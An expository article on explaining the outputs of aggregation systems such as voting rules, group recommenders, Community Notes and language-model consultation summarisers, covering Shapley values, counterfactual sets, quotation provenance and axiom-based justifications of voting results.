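# Explainability requirements for systems that combine many people's votes, ratings and opinions

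## What aggregation systems do and what there is to explain

An aggregation system combines input from many people into one output, such as a winner, a ranking or a summary. Elections are the oldest example. Software now does similar work for friends choosing a restaurant, social media users judging one another's fact-checks, and ministries handling tens of thousands of consultation responses. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the inputs into the output. The profile is the full set of participants' inputs, such as all the ballots or all the ratings. An explainability requirement obliges the system's operator to explain why a particular profile led to a particular result.

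Much of the research on explainable AI deals with complicated models that make a prediction about one person, who wants to know how the model reached it. But people can also want an explanation when an aggregation rule simply adds up numbers. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) surveys explanations in the field that designs rules for collective decisions among people with private preferences. It attributes the difficulty to conflict between those preferences. An outcome will often go against someone's preferences, and since no single rule is the correct one, that person can always ask why the system did not use another.

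### Four kinds of system

A voting rule takes ballots and returns one or more winners. Many rules exist because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no method of turning voters' rankings of three or more options into a common ranking can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions at once. Cities have to choose a rule for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compares two possible rules. The Greedy rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it together. Equal Shares is harder to explain to voters, which the study gives as a reason a city might hesitate to adopt it. The need to explain a rule can therefore influence which one a city uses.

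Group recommenders suggest an item, such as a film, trip or restaurant, for several people to enjoy together. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two designs. Some systems predict how much each member would like each item and then combine the predictions. Others merge the members' tastes into a single model of the group and look for items that fit it. A system with a merged model can only explain its suggestions in terms of the whole group ("groups that like this also like that"), while a system with separate predictions can mention what one member wanted. The rules for combining ratings come from voting theory. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot and Tintarev, 2025) uses three of them. The additive rule picks the option with the highest total rating, least misery picks the option whose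 lowest rating is highest, and approval picks the option with the most ratings above a threshold.

Bridging systems rank items by the approval of people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The largest is Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and rate each other's notes. Birdwatch at first used majority vote, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025). X now shows a note only when it has support across political camps, which the software infers from contributors' past ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), this is meant to keep any one ideological group from capturing the system. A note can therefore get many "helpful" ratings and still not appear, as *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out, and most notes are never shown. Meta has modelled its programme on X's.

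Language models can summarise free text from thousands of people as a list of themes or a few pages of prose. The British government's tool for this is Consult, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described in a public record in May 2025. A language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges duplicate topics into one list and rewords them neutrally. Officials review and edit the list before the model assigns topics to each response, giving a reason for every choice. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. As of July 2026, departments had to join a waitlist,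 and a full rollout was planned for 2027.

### One table of ratings, three winners

Suppose that five people rate three restaurants, X, Y and Z, from 1 to 5.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total (additive rule) | **20** | 15 | 17 |
| Lowest rating (least misery) | 2 | **3** | 1 |
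| Ratings above 3 (approval) | 3 | 0 | **4** |

From the same ratings, the additive rule picks X, least misery picks Y, and approval picks Z. An explanation of the result therefore has to mention the rule, and the rule's name may not be enough. If approval counts ratings of 3 or more instead of ratings above 3, the tallies become 4, 5 and 4, and the winner changes from Z to Y even though nobody has changed their ratings.

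The example deliberately includes Member 5, whose tastes differ from everyone else's. Waterschoot and Tintarev built the groups for their user study the same way, because a group that agrees needs no explanation.

### Inputs, rule and output

Each input in the table is a number that a member chose, but many systems use other kinds of input. A group recommender may combine predicted ratings for restaurants that nobody in the group has tried, so "why did we get X?" is partly a question about the predictions. Consult counts themes that a model has assigned to people's written responses, and people do not always agree on the right themes. The Incubator for AI, the government team behind Consult, tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. In its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), two reviewers checked the same 1,000 responses for each of 17 questions and settled on identical themes for 65%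 of the responses. Both started from the themes that Consult had proposed, so they might well have agreed less often if they had worked from scratch. Someone who disputes the summary of a consultation may be objecting to the themes the model assigned to their own answer.

People can ask what the aggregation rule is, what settings it has and who chose it. Groups want different rules for different purposes. Felfernig and colleagues report a tendency towards least misery for cars and apartments and towards averaging for restaurants and films. Some rules also depend on past decisions. In one of their worked examples, a member got their way in 4 of 8 earlier decisions while the group average was 6 of 8, so the system raises that member's weights by a quarter, from 0.3 to 0.375 on one criterion. The same tastes can then lead to a different choice next month, and no one could work out why from the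 current ratings.

When a system uses a language model, the aggregation rule may be a paragraph of English. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a model to label every opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and to declare overall agreement if more than half of all opinions, including the unclear ones, agree. Given two opinions for, one against and two unclear, the test fails, since 2 is less than 2.5, although supporters outnumber opponents two to one. A reader of the finished consensus statement could not guess this. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a British government consultation tool in which several language models vote on how to classify each person's response. The response goes under a theme only if most of the models agree.

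The output can need explaining too, because the meaning of a prose summary is often less definite than that of a result such as "X wins". Canada's ministry of innovation, ISED, used four language models, with human reviewers, on about 64,600 responses to a consultation about AI policy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) begins its findings by saying that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep talent, but does not give the number who did. The news site BetaKit counted keywords in the responses ISED had published and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6% (*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). Keywords are a crude measure, since a person who writes "ethics" may be dismissing the worry, but the official summary gives no figures for comparison.

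ISED applied the same method to 32 reports from its expert task force. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist (2026) objects that the experts said bluntly that Canada does good research but fails to turn it into anything, and that the summary recast this as a set of parallel priorities with few trade-offs. Geist relied on chatbot digests of the reports, so part of his evidence compares one machine summary with another. The reports are public, so anyone can read them to settle the matter.

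### Explanation, justification and trace

An operator who has to say why X won under the additive rule can give a trace, an explanation or a justification. A trace records the steps the algorithm took. Here, it would show that the algorithm added 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 to get 20, did the same for Y and Z, and returned the option with the largest sum. An explanation is an account of why the system gave this output for this profile. In this case, the rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and three ratings of 5 put X three points ahead of Z despite the low rating from member 5. A justification is an argument, from principles the reader accepts, that the output is a good one. The operator could argue that X gives the group the most satisfaction overall, and that this is what a group should want from a restaurant.

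For five people and three restaurants, the trace is short enough to serve as the explanation, but this quickly stops being true. A language model's trace is too much arithmetic for anyone to read, and DSIT acknowledges in its record on Consult that the model's decision-making is opaque and its conclusions hard to explain. Logging the inputs and outputs of each step of the pipeline helps, but the log does not show why the model put one response under "freedom of choice" and another under "food labelling".

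A justification, unlike an explanation, can be sound even if the system reached its result some other way. Four of the five members rate Z above 3, which is a fair argument for Z whether the system used the approval rule or drew lots. There is also an argument for Y, since nobody rates it below 3. The stock sentences used by group recommenders mix explanation and justification. Felfernig and colleagues give two versions for least misery. In one, they name the member whose low rating set the group's score, which explains how the score arose. In the other, they say the choice "avoids misery within the group", which mostly argues for the result.

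Researchers do not use these words uniformly, and Suryanarayana and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as an explanation of a collective decision. Most of the work they survey is on justification, which in voting usually means an argument from axioms. These are stated principles that a rule should satisfy, such as that a unanimous favourite wins. Whether the argument persuades readers depends on their view of the axioms. The survey gives an example in which three housemates share a total rent of 3 dollars. Each values a different room at 3 dollars and the other two at nothing. One solution charges the first housemate the full 3 dollars and lets the others live free. It is envy-free, meaning that no one would rather have another person's room at that room's price. The first housemate pays exactly what their room is worth to them, and would be no better off with a free room that they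 consider worthless. The justification is correct, but the housemate who pays all the rent has good reason to be dissatisfied with it.

The budgeting experiment in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* explained the same outcomes in three ways. One group of participants got a walk-through of how the Greedy rule and Equal Shares had computed their results. A second group saw a graph of how much 200 simulated voters benefited from each result, and a third saw how the money was divided across districts and types of project. Only the walk-through explains how the rules work. The graph and the breakdown describe the results, and a reader would use them mainly to judge whether a result is fair.

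### Who asks

A participant wants to know whether the system processed their contribution and how. This matters in public consultations because the government's AI tool Consult will handle major ones without officials reading every response individually, according to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Officials will still review the themes and how the responses are sorted into them. Consult has no appeals process of its own, on the ground that it makes no decisions, and complaints go to the department that runs the consultation.

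An outvoted participant also needs a reason to accept the result. Suryanarayana and colleagues contrast this person with a rejected loan applicant, who can learn what to change before the next application. Member 5, however, could not have made Y win with any ratings, because under the additive rule even a 5 for Y and a 1 for X would leave Y on 17 and X on 19. Even if different ratings could have changed the result, suggesting them would mean advising member 5 to misstate their tastes. The explanation can still show that the rule treated member 5 like everyone else, and what would have been wrong with the alternatives.

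The decision-maker acts on the output or can overrule it. One of the survey's examples is the staff of a refugee resettlement agency, who need to be able to override an algorithm's proposed placements. Another is a committee that cannot agree on a voting rule and starts from the properties it wants a rule to have. A civil servant drafting a consultation report is in the same position. These readers know the subject but don't have to know the algorithm. They most need to see where the output is fragile, for instance that the choice between Y and Z depends on whether a rating of 3 counts as approval.

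An auditor is outside the system and has no stake in where the group eats. The auditor checks whether the operator applied the stated rule to all the inputs in the same way each time. This check requires the exact rule, the output, and the profile or a reliable substitute for it, and a persuasive explanation can't replace them.

These readers place five demands on an explanation. It should point to the inputs on which the output rests (evidence) and correctly describe how the system produced the output (faithfulness). Someone other than the operator should be able to test it (checkability), and the people who receive it should be able to understand it and act on it (usability). It should not expose what individual participants said or how they voted (privacy).

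## Explaining an output by the inputs behind it

People who ask for the evidence behind an output may want to know its provenance, which inputs influenced it, or which inputs were sufficient to produce it. Provenance is the record that links a part of the output to the inputs it came from. If a consultation report says that respondents worried about cost, the provenance of that statement is the set of responses that mention cost. An input influenced the output if the output would have been different without it. A set of inputs is sufficient if the output would have been the same whatever everyone else had said.

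Provenance, influence and sufficiency can pick out different ballots even when the rule only counts votes. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40. All 100 ballots belong to the provenance of the result. No single ballot had any influence, since A would still have won without it. Any 51 of the ballots for A are sufficient, because A wins however the other 49 people vote.

Explaining an output by its inputs doesn't provide evidence that the output is true or wise. The ratings behind a Community Note explain why the platform showed it, but to judge whether the note is accurate, a reader needs the sources it cites. Those sources may have influenced the raters, but the software works from the ratings. Similarly, four approvals explain why a group is going to restaurant Z, but don't show that the food is good.

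Many of the tools for finding such evidence come from machine learning. Suryanarayana and colleagues compare understanding how people's preferences combine into a decision with understanding how features contribute to a model's output. Research on explaining predictions has also borrowed from the study of voting. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) draws on a priori voting power, which measures a voter's potential to affect outcomes. This potential can differ from the voter's actual influence. All five members of the group in the ratings table have the same power before anyone rates a restaurant, and only their ratings make one of them matter more than the others.

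### One winner, two rivals

Under the approval rule, Z wins with four ratings above 3, against three for X and none for Y. We can test for influence by removing the members one at a time. Without member 4, Z and X tie with three approvals each. Without member 1, 2 or 3, Z and X each lose an approval, and Z still wins by 3 to 2. Removing member 5 changes nothing. By this test, the explanation for Z beating X is member 4 alone, the only person who approves of Z but not of X.

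The same test identifies no one as a reason Z beat Y, although four people clearly produced Z's lead of 4 to 0. Without any one member, Z would still lead by at least 3.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by dividing the credit among the members. We add the members one at a time and recalculate Z's lead over Y after each addition, using only the ratings of the members added so far. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the lead when they are added, taken over all possible orders. Members 1 to 4 each add 1 in every order and member 5 adds 0, so the values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to the lead of 4. For Z's lead over X, the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

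The order does not matter here because approvals add up. It would matter under least misery, because a low rating changes the group's score only if nobody who arrived earlier gave a lower one. The definition averages over orders to account for such cases.

The evidence for an output therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) treats an explanation as an answer to "why A rather than B?", where the choice of B determines which reasons count. For example, the additive rule picks X, with 20 points against 17 for Z and 15 for Y. Member 5 gave X a 2, Z a 1 and Y a 3. These ratings add a point to X's lead over Z but take a point off its lead over Y, so whether member 5 helped X depends on which of the two X is compared with.

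Most people will just ask "why Z?", so the operator has to choose another option to compare Z with. The runner-up is a sensible default because it came closest to winning, but the explanation should name the runner-up.

The answer also depends on whether taking an input away means leaving a member out or changing their rating. Member 4 is the only one whose absence would have prevented Z from winning outright, but any member could have prevented it by rating differently. If member 1 had given Z a 3 instead of a 4 and kept the 5 for X, the two restaurants would have tied at 3, and the same is true for members 2 and 3. If member 5 had given X a 4, they would have tied at 4. A statement such as "member 4 decided it" is therefore true only when explaining the effect of absences. It also exposes member 4 to the rest of the group.

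Six ratings are sufficient to show that Z beat X. The four ratings of 4 for Z guarantee it four approvals, and the low ratings from members 4 and 5 limit X to three, even with the 5s from members 1 to 3. Adding any two of the 3s for Y shows that Z also beat Y. So eight of the 15 ratings in the table are enough to prove that Z won, including one from member 5, who had no influence by the test of absence.

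### When no ballot is decisive

Z's lead over Y is a small example of an overdetermined outcome, meaning one with more support than it needed. Most election results are also overdetermined. In the 60 to 40 vote, 10 of A's voters would have to switch to B to produce a tie, and 11 to make B win.

A simple test of influence counts a vote as a cause of an election result only if switching that vote would have changed the result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern point out that by this test nobody's vote caused an 11–0 win, because no single switch would have changed it. They instead count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive under some other arrangement of the votes. They define its degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five others have to switch before one vote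 is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, it is 1 for each voter who chose the winner. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says that this measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

A minimal reversing set is a group of inputs whose change would reverse the result, and a minimal sufficient set is a group of inputs that settles the result. In both cases, every input in the group is needed. The table below compares the smallest sets of each kind with the Shapley values and the degree of responsibility for three elections with 100 voters. The Shapley values divide A's lead among the voters, and the degree of responsibility measures each voter's responsibility for keeping B from winning.

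| | A wins 51–49 | A wins 60–40 | A wins 100–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches needed for B to win | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| Ballots that guarantee A's win | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Shapley value of each ballot for A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility of each voter for A | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/51 |

Only the first and last rows reflect how close the vote was. The Shapley value is the same in a landslide as in a near-tie, because each ballot for A always adds one vote to A's lead. If we instead scored the outcome as won or lost, held the 40 ballots for B fixed, and divided the credit among A's voters, each would get 1/60. That share shows how many supporters A had but gives little information about the margin.

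Reversing sets have a different weakness, which is that they are not unique. There are about 343 billion ways to choose 11 people from A's 60 voters, and no group explains A's win better than any other. It is informative to report that the number is 11, but any particular list of 11 names would be arbitrary. The same applies to sufficient sets, of which there are about 15 billion.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows, for machine-learning models, that each minimal set of one kind, sufficient or reversing, includes at least one member of every set of the other kind, and that removing any member would make it miss one. In the 60 to 40 vote, any 50 ballots for A are enough to keep B from winning. If eleven of A's voters switch, only 49 remain, so the eleven must include at least one person from every such group of 50. An operator who can list all the sufficient sets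 can therefore work out the reversing sets, and vice versa.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, make the case for sufficient sets. They argue that explaining separately why each loser lost does not necessarily explain well why the winner won. Publishing all the vote counts would let experts recompute the result, but would give other readers no new insight. Their minimal supports are minimal sufficient sets made up of individual voters' preferences between two candidates. One example has five voters and four candidates, and so 30 such preferences. The rule, called maximin, scores each candidate by its worst result against any rival. Nine preferences are enough to explain why candidate *a* wins, because they show that three of the five voters prefer *a* to each of the other three candidates. Candidate *a* therefore scores at least 3,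 and every other candidate scores at most 2. Another minimal support for the same result has 13 preferences and is much harder to put into words, so they recommend using the smallest. A small support is also easier to check, for instance if someone has to call voters back to confirm what they said.

These proofs can be long. Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets a point each time a voter prefers it to a rival. By the paper's formulas, the smallest support for a Borda winner with 100 voters and four candidates contains between 225 and 450 of the 600 pairwise preferences. A list that long is impractical to read, but a reader could follow a summary.

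For a plain majority vote, the best evidence is probably the count and the number of switches that would have reversed the result. The rule treats every ballot for the same candidate alike, so singling out some of them adds nothing to the explanation. Shapley values become more useful when participants carry different weights. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a case where one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both vote for the winner. If voters may split their votes, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because that vote becomes decisive if the first voter splits 500 to 500. The two voters' Shapley values for the winner's lead would be 1,000 and 1, which seems to describe their contributions to the win much better.

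### Reversing sets in recommender systems

A recommender system combines very different inputs, so it can be useful to know which of them, if changed, would reverse the result. An explanation that identifies these inputs is usually called a counterfactual explanation. Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019), in *PRINCE*, define it as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would change the top recommendation. In their example, an online shop recommends a backpack to Alice, but would have recommended an iPad if she had not bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera or rated a power bank.

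Trying every combination of actions would take too long, since a user with 30 actions has about a billion combinations. PRINCE has a shortcut for one type of recommender, which scores items by how often a random walk through a network of users and products lands on them. For each possible replacement, the algorithm calculates how strongly each of the user's actions favours the current recommendation over that replacement. It deletes the most favourable actions first, until the replacement scores higher, and then keeps the shortest list of deletions across all replacements. In a toy example with two actions, one favours the current item by 0.095 and the other favours the replacement by 0.022. After the first is deleted, the replacement scores 0.110 and the current item 0.078. In the restaurant example, the same procedure would delete member 4 first.

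The method leaves out other people's actions, partly to protect their privacy and partly because Alice can't change them, but her recommendation still depended on them. The explanation is the smallest set of her own actions whose removal would change the recommendation. A smaller set might exist if other people's actions were included.

A group recommender has to draw on more than one person's actions. In *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals*, Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis (2026) delete a set of items that the members have rated or otherwise interacted with, rerun the recommender and check whether the recommended item has dropped out of the group's top ten. They compared several ways of searching for such a set, using simulated groups of five and MovieLens, a large set of film ratings. Deleting items in order of a relevance score until the recommended item dropped out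 took 134 items on average. Then restoring every item that proved unnecessary reduced the average to 2.9. Searching small stretches of the ranked list and then testing every combination within a successful stretch gave an average of 1.3.

All three lists are genuine reversing sets for the same recommendations, but someone who received the list of 134 films would get a very misleading impression of what mattered. Short lists can also take more computation to find. On sparser data from Amazon, the method with the shortest lists needed about 688 runs of the recommender per explanation, compared with 53 for the quickest method. None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible set, and the study covers only systems that average the members' predicted ratings.

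Stratigi and colleagues also worry that a person may feel singled out if every item in the explanation comes from their history. The paper's fairness score is high when each member's history contains a similar number of the listed items, and the shortest lists scored highest, at about 1.9. But the score is a poor guide for short lists. By its formula, a list with one item from one member's history scores about 2.5, even though no other member's history contributes to it. A list with ten items from each of four members and 15 from the fifth scores only 0.5. Stratigi and colleagues advise reading the score alongside the length of the explanation.

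A reversing set is easy to test by deleting its inputs and checking whether the output changes. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods this way. Deleting PRINCE's sets removed the target item from the user's top three in 14 to 21% of cases, depending on the dataset. The test was harder than the one PRINCE was built for, because it used a different type of recommender and required the target to leave the top three, whereas PRINCE is designed only to displace it from first place. LXR, a newer method, succeeded in 71 to 81% of cases. On the densest dataset, its sets had about 11 items and PRINCE's had about 10.

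A very large set of inputs explains little beyond the fact that different data would have led to a different recommendation. Another method, tested on a recommender that uses the whole network of users and items, removed the target in 98% of cases on that dense dataset, but it changed an average of about 222,000 links in a dataset with 575,000. Nguyen and colleagues also timed the methods and found that the one based on Shapley values slowed down considerably on larger datasets. An exact calculation of Shapley values has to consider every subset of the inputs, of which there are 32 for five people and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

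Other recent work tries to make reversing sets more helpful to readers. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) uses explanations that also name the replacement. In one example, the system recommended *John Wick* because of two films the user had liked, and would otherwise have recommended *Mean Girls*. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) looks for changes that are believable as well as effective. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) gives the reversing set and a sample of the user's other activity to a language model, which turns them into prose. The prose is easier to read than a list of items, but its accuracy can't be tested by deleting the items and rerunning the recommender, which tests only the set.

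### From topics back to quotations

With free text, provenance is usually the first thing to establish. A reader who sees "age verification" in a list of themes will want to know who raised it and in what words. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to answer such questions about responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. The call drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025, on subjects such as manipulative design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

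1. The researchers set aside three responses that were empty or unavailable, which left 4,322. Most were short texts typed into a web form. The rest included 259 PDF documents, after the researchers had taken out attachments such as academic papers.
2. Software converts the PDFs to text and strips out repeated headers, page numbers, contents pages and pages that look garbled or have fewer than 30 words. It flags any document that loses more than two pages.
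3. The software splits the PDFs into paragraphs and scores each paragraph by its length and its proportions of letters and digits. Paragraphs with low scores generally do not go to the language model, but the pipeline records that it skipped them and why. Text from the web form skips the scoring and goes to the model whole.
4. The model, GPT-5 nano, reads one passage at a time. The prompt tells it to label only topics that the passage explicitly raises, and to copy out the exact words that support each label. The model chooses from seven predefined topics where one fits and makes up a label where none does. If a passage contains only names, signatures or procedural text, it should return nothing.
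5. The model made up 1,458 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. Software and a manual review reduced them to 224.
6. The pipeline attaches the source paragraph to each label and its quotations. On a public dashboard, readers can go from a topic to a quotation, and from there to the paragraph and the full submission.

The result was 15,368 topic annotations supported by 20,951 quotations. Bertaglia and colleagues then checked the quotations against the source paragraphs by exact matching and by fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences. They found a match for 99.1% and acknowledge that the model may have made up some of the remaining quotations, which number about 190.

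A match rate of 99.1% is good evidence that the model copied its quotations from the submissions, but it doesn't show whether a quotation supports its label. Suppose a trade association writes "we have seen no evidence that addictive design is widespread", and the model files this under addictive design. The quotation is exact and the topic is right, but the pipeline records topics and not positions, so it counts this sentence together with complaints about addictive design. A quotation under an entirely wrong label would also pass the check. Requiring at least one quotation for every label doesn't help, because a model can always find something to copy. Labels are also merged after the model has finished, so a reader may find a quotation under a topic that the model never gave it. The dashboard does make these changes visible by offering both versions of the labels.

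The match rate also doesn't show what the pipeline missed. The model returned nothing for 33.6% of the passages it received. Bertaglia and colleagues suspect that the instruction to ignore names and procedural text accounts for some of this, but they leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work. The record of skipped paragraphs is valuable because it lets an outsider read what the model never saw. According to the paper, the scoring works less well on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements. Responses typed into the web form bypass the scoring, so only those who sent a PDF, mostly institutions with a detailed position paper, risk losing text at this step.

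Two further checks would fill much of this gap. People could read a random sample of quotations and judge whether each one supports its label. They could also read a random sample of the skipped and empty passages and look for missed topics. Anyone with the time could do both using the stored files.

Even perfect provenance would not show how much each submission influenced the result. The dashboard shows each topic with a representative quotation and the number of submissions that raise it. Removing the quoted submission would lower that number by only one, even though a vivid quotation may look like the reason the topic ranks so high.

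## Justifying an outcome from stated principles

A voter can know which ballots led to a result, check the arithmetic, and still not see why the result should stand. Suppose that two people rank three options *abc*, from best to worst, and a third ranks them *cba*. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so *a* scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, *b* scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, *c* scores 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, and *a* wins. The third voter can confirm all this and still ask why points should be counted that way. The Veto rule, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last, would have elected *b*.

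Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainable Voting* that when voters get any explanation of a result under such a rule, it is often just a trace of the algorithm. A trace lets voters verify that the operator applied the rule correctly, but is unlikely to convince them that the decision is good. The paper's reviewers debated its approach at length, and according to the summary published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), an explanation should show why an option won, not merely why a particular rule chose it.

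An operator could reply that the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, as the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1974. Endriss (2024), in *Explainability in Social Choice*, lists several problems with this kind of reply. Such theorems exist for only a few rules, and some rely on unattractive axioms. Most voters could not follow the proof. The theorem also covers every possible election, while the voters only care about their own. The alternative is to apply the axioms directly to the ballots cast.

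### From three ballots to a winner

In *Arguing about Voting Rules*, Cailloux and Endriss (2016) imagine software that takes a doubtful voter through such an argument and asks for agreement at each step. For the three ballots above, the argument has three steps.

1. Consider the first voter alone, who submitted *abc*. Everyone in this one-person election has *a* as their favourite, so *a* should win. This is unanimity, and researchers call the one-voter version faithfulness.
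2. Consider the other two voters, who submitted *abc* and *cba*. Whichever two options we compare, one voter prefers the first and the other prefers the second. All three options should therefore tie. This is cancellation.
3. Put the two groups together. If two separate groups have winners in common, those common winners should win when the groups vote as one. This is reinforcement. The first group elects *a* and the second elects *a*, *b* and *c*, so *a* should win.

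A voter who accepts the three principles has to accept *a* as the outcome, without needing to add up points or accept the Borda rule. The Borda scores give the same outcome.

A voter who doesn't accept *a* can point to the step where they disagree. A supporter of Veto can accept reinforcement and still conclude that *b* should win. Under Veto, the first ballot makes *a* and *b* joint winners, because it ranks only *c* last. The other two ballots elect *b*, the only option that neither of them ranks last. *b* is the only winner the two groups share, so by reinforcement it wins overall. Much of the dispute between the two rules is therefore about whether opposite ballots cancel out or favour the compromise between them, which is much easier to discuss than which formula to use.

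### What counts as a justification

*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) defines this kind of argument. A justification consists of a normative basis and an explanation. The normative basis is a set of axioms, which in the example are faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement. The explanation is a set of instances of those axioms, each applying an axiom to particular ballots. For example, "voters 2 and 3 alone should produce a three-way tie" is an instance of cancellation, a general principle about balanced ballots. A justification must meet four conditions: adequacy, relevance, explanatoriness and nontriviality.

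Adequacy means that the audience accepts every axiom in the normative basis. The argument for *a* is not adequate for the supporter of Veto, who rejects cancellation. Some axioms also require more agreement than others. Under the Pareto principle, an option should not win if every voter prefers the same rival to it. This principle implies faithfulness but is a stronger assumption, so an operator with a sceptical audience may do better to rely on faithfulness.

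Relevance means that the explanation uses only instances of axioms in the normative basis. If the operator asked voters to agree only to faithfulness and reinforcement, and then used cancellation to declare a tie between the second and third ballots, the justification would fail because no one had agreed to cancellation.

Explanatoriness requires that every voting rule that complies with the instances produce the result, and that every instance be necessary. Without the second step of the example, a voting rule could elect *c* from the second and third ballots. The two groups would then have no winner in common, so reinforcement would not apply and the overall result would not be determined. An explanation with an unnecessary fourth instance would also fail the requirement.

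Nontriviality means that at least one voting rule satisfies every axiom in the normative basis. This rules out sets of axioms that sound reasonable one by one but contradict each other. For example, under the Condorcet principle, an option that a majority prefers to each of its rivals (a Condorcet winner) should win outright. This principle conflicts with reinforcement, so an operator who relied on both in their full form could find arguments for incompatible results.

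Boixel and Endriss prove that one normative basis cannot justify two different results for the same ballots. Nontriviality requires that some rule satisfy all the axioms in the basis, and therefore all their instances. If some instances forced *a* to win and others forced *b* to win, that rule would have to return both results for the same ballots, which is impossible.

### Searching for an argument

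The program by Boixel and Endriss finds justifications by looking for contradictions. It takes all the instances of the accepted axioms and adds the statement that *a* is not the winner. If these can't all be true together, it looks for a group of statements that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were removed. The explanation is that group without the added statement. Because reinforcement connects an election to smaller ones, the program also has to consider elections in which only some of the voters take part. Even three voters and three options give 342 possible elections. Finding all the justifications for one result took between 5 and 30 minutes.

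Boixel and Endriss tried this on all 216 ways three people can rank three options. They used seven axioms: the five already mentioned, plus anonymity (equal treatment of voters) and neutrality (equal treatment of options). In 12 cases, the ballots are symmetrical, as with *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and the program could justify only a three-way tie. The other 204 cases have a Condorcet winner, and the program could justify only that winner.

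The Condorcet principle does this in one step, but some people consider it too close to a voting rule to serve as a basic principle. Without it, the program still found an argument for the Condorcet winner in 168 of the 204 cases. In 24 of these, all three voters had the same favourite. Another 90 resembled the example above, where two ballots cancel out and the third decides the outcome. The remaining 54 needed a combination of Pareto, anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement.

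Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) present a faster method in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*. It starts from the actual election and moves outwards to other elections that an axiom connects to it, so it doesn't have to generate every instance of the axioms. They describe it as efficient enough for decisions of practical interest. But the tests were small, with four candidates and five to eight voters, according to the Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, a catalogue of voting experiments.

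### How long the argument has to be

Cailloux and Endriss give a procedure that uses six axioms to construct an argument for the Borda result of any election, without a search. In their example, two people rank four options as *abdc* and *cbad*, and *a* and *b* tie with 4 points each. The formal proof takes 16 steps even with only two ballots. Cailloux and Endriss left open how long such proofs could become, and Peters and colleagues point out that nobody would read a proof with a thousand steps.

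Peters and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to m², where m is the number of options, so doubling the options roughly quadruples the upper limit. Their proof starts from pairwise margins. The margin of *a* over *b* is the number of voters who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. The margins for all m(m−1)/2 pairs of options are enough to find the Borda winner, because an option's score is half the sum of its margins plus a constant that is the same for every option. In the three-voter example, *a* has a margin of 1 over each rival, *b* has margins of −1 and 1, and *c* has two margins of −1. Half the sums are 1, 0 and −1, and adding the constant 3 gives scores of 4, 3 and 2.

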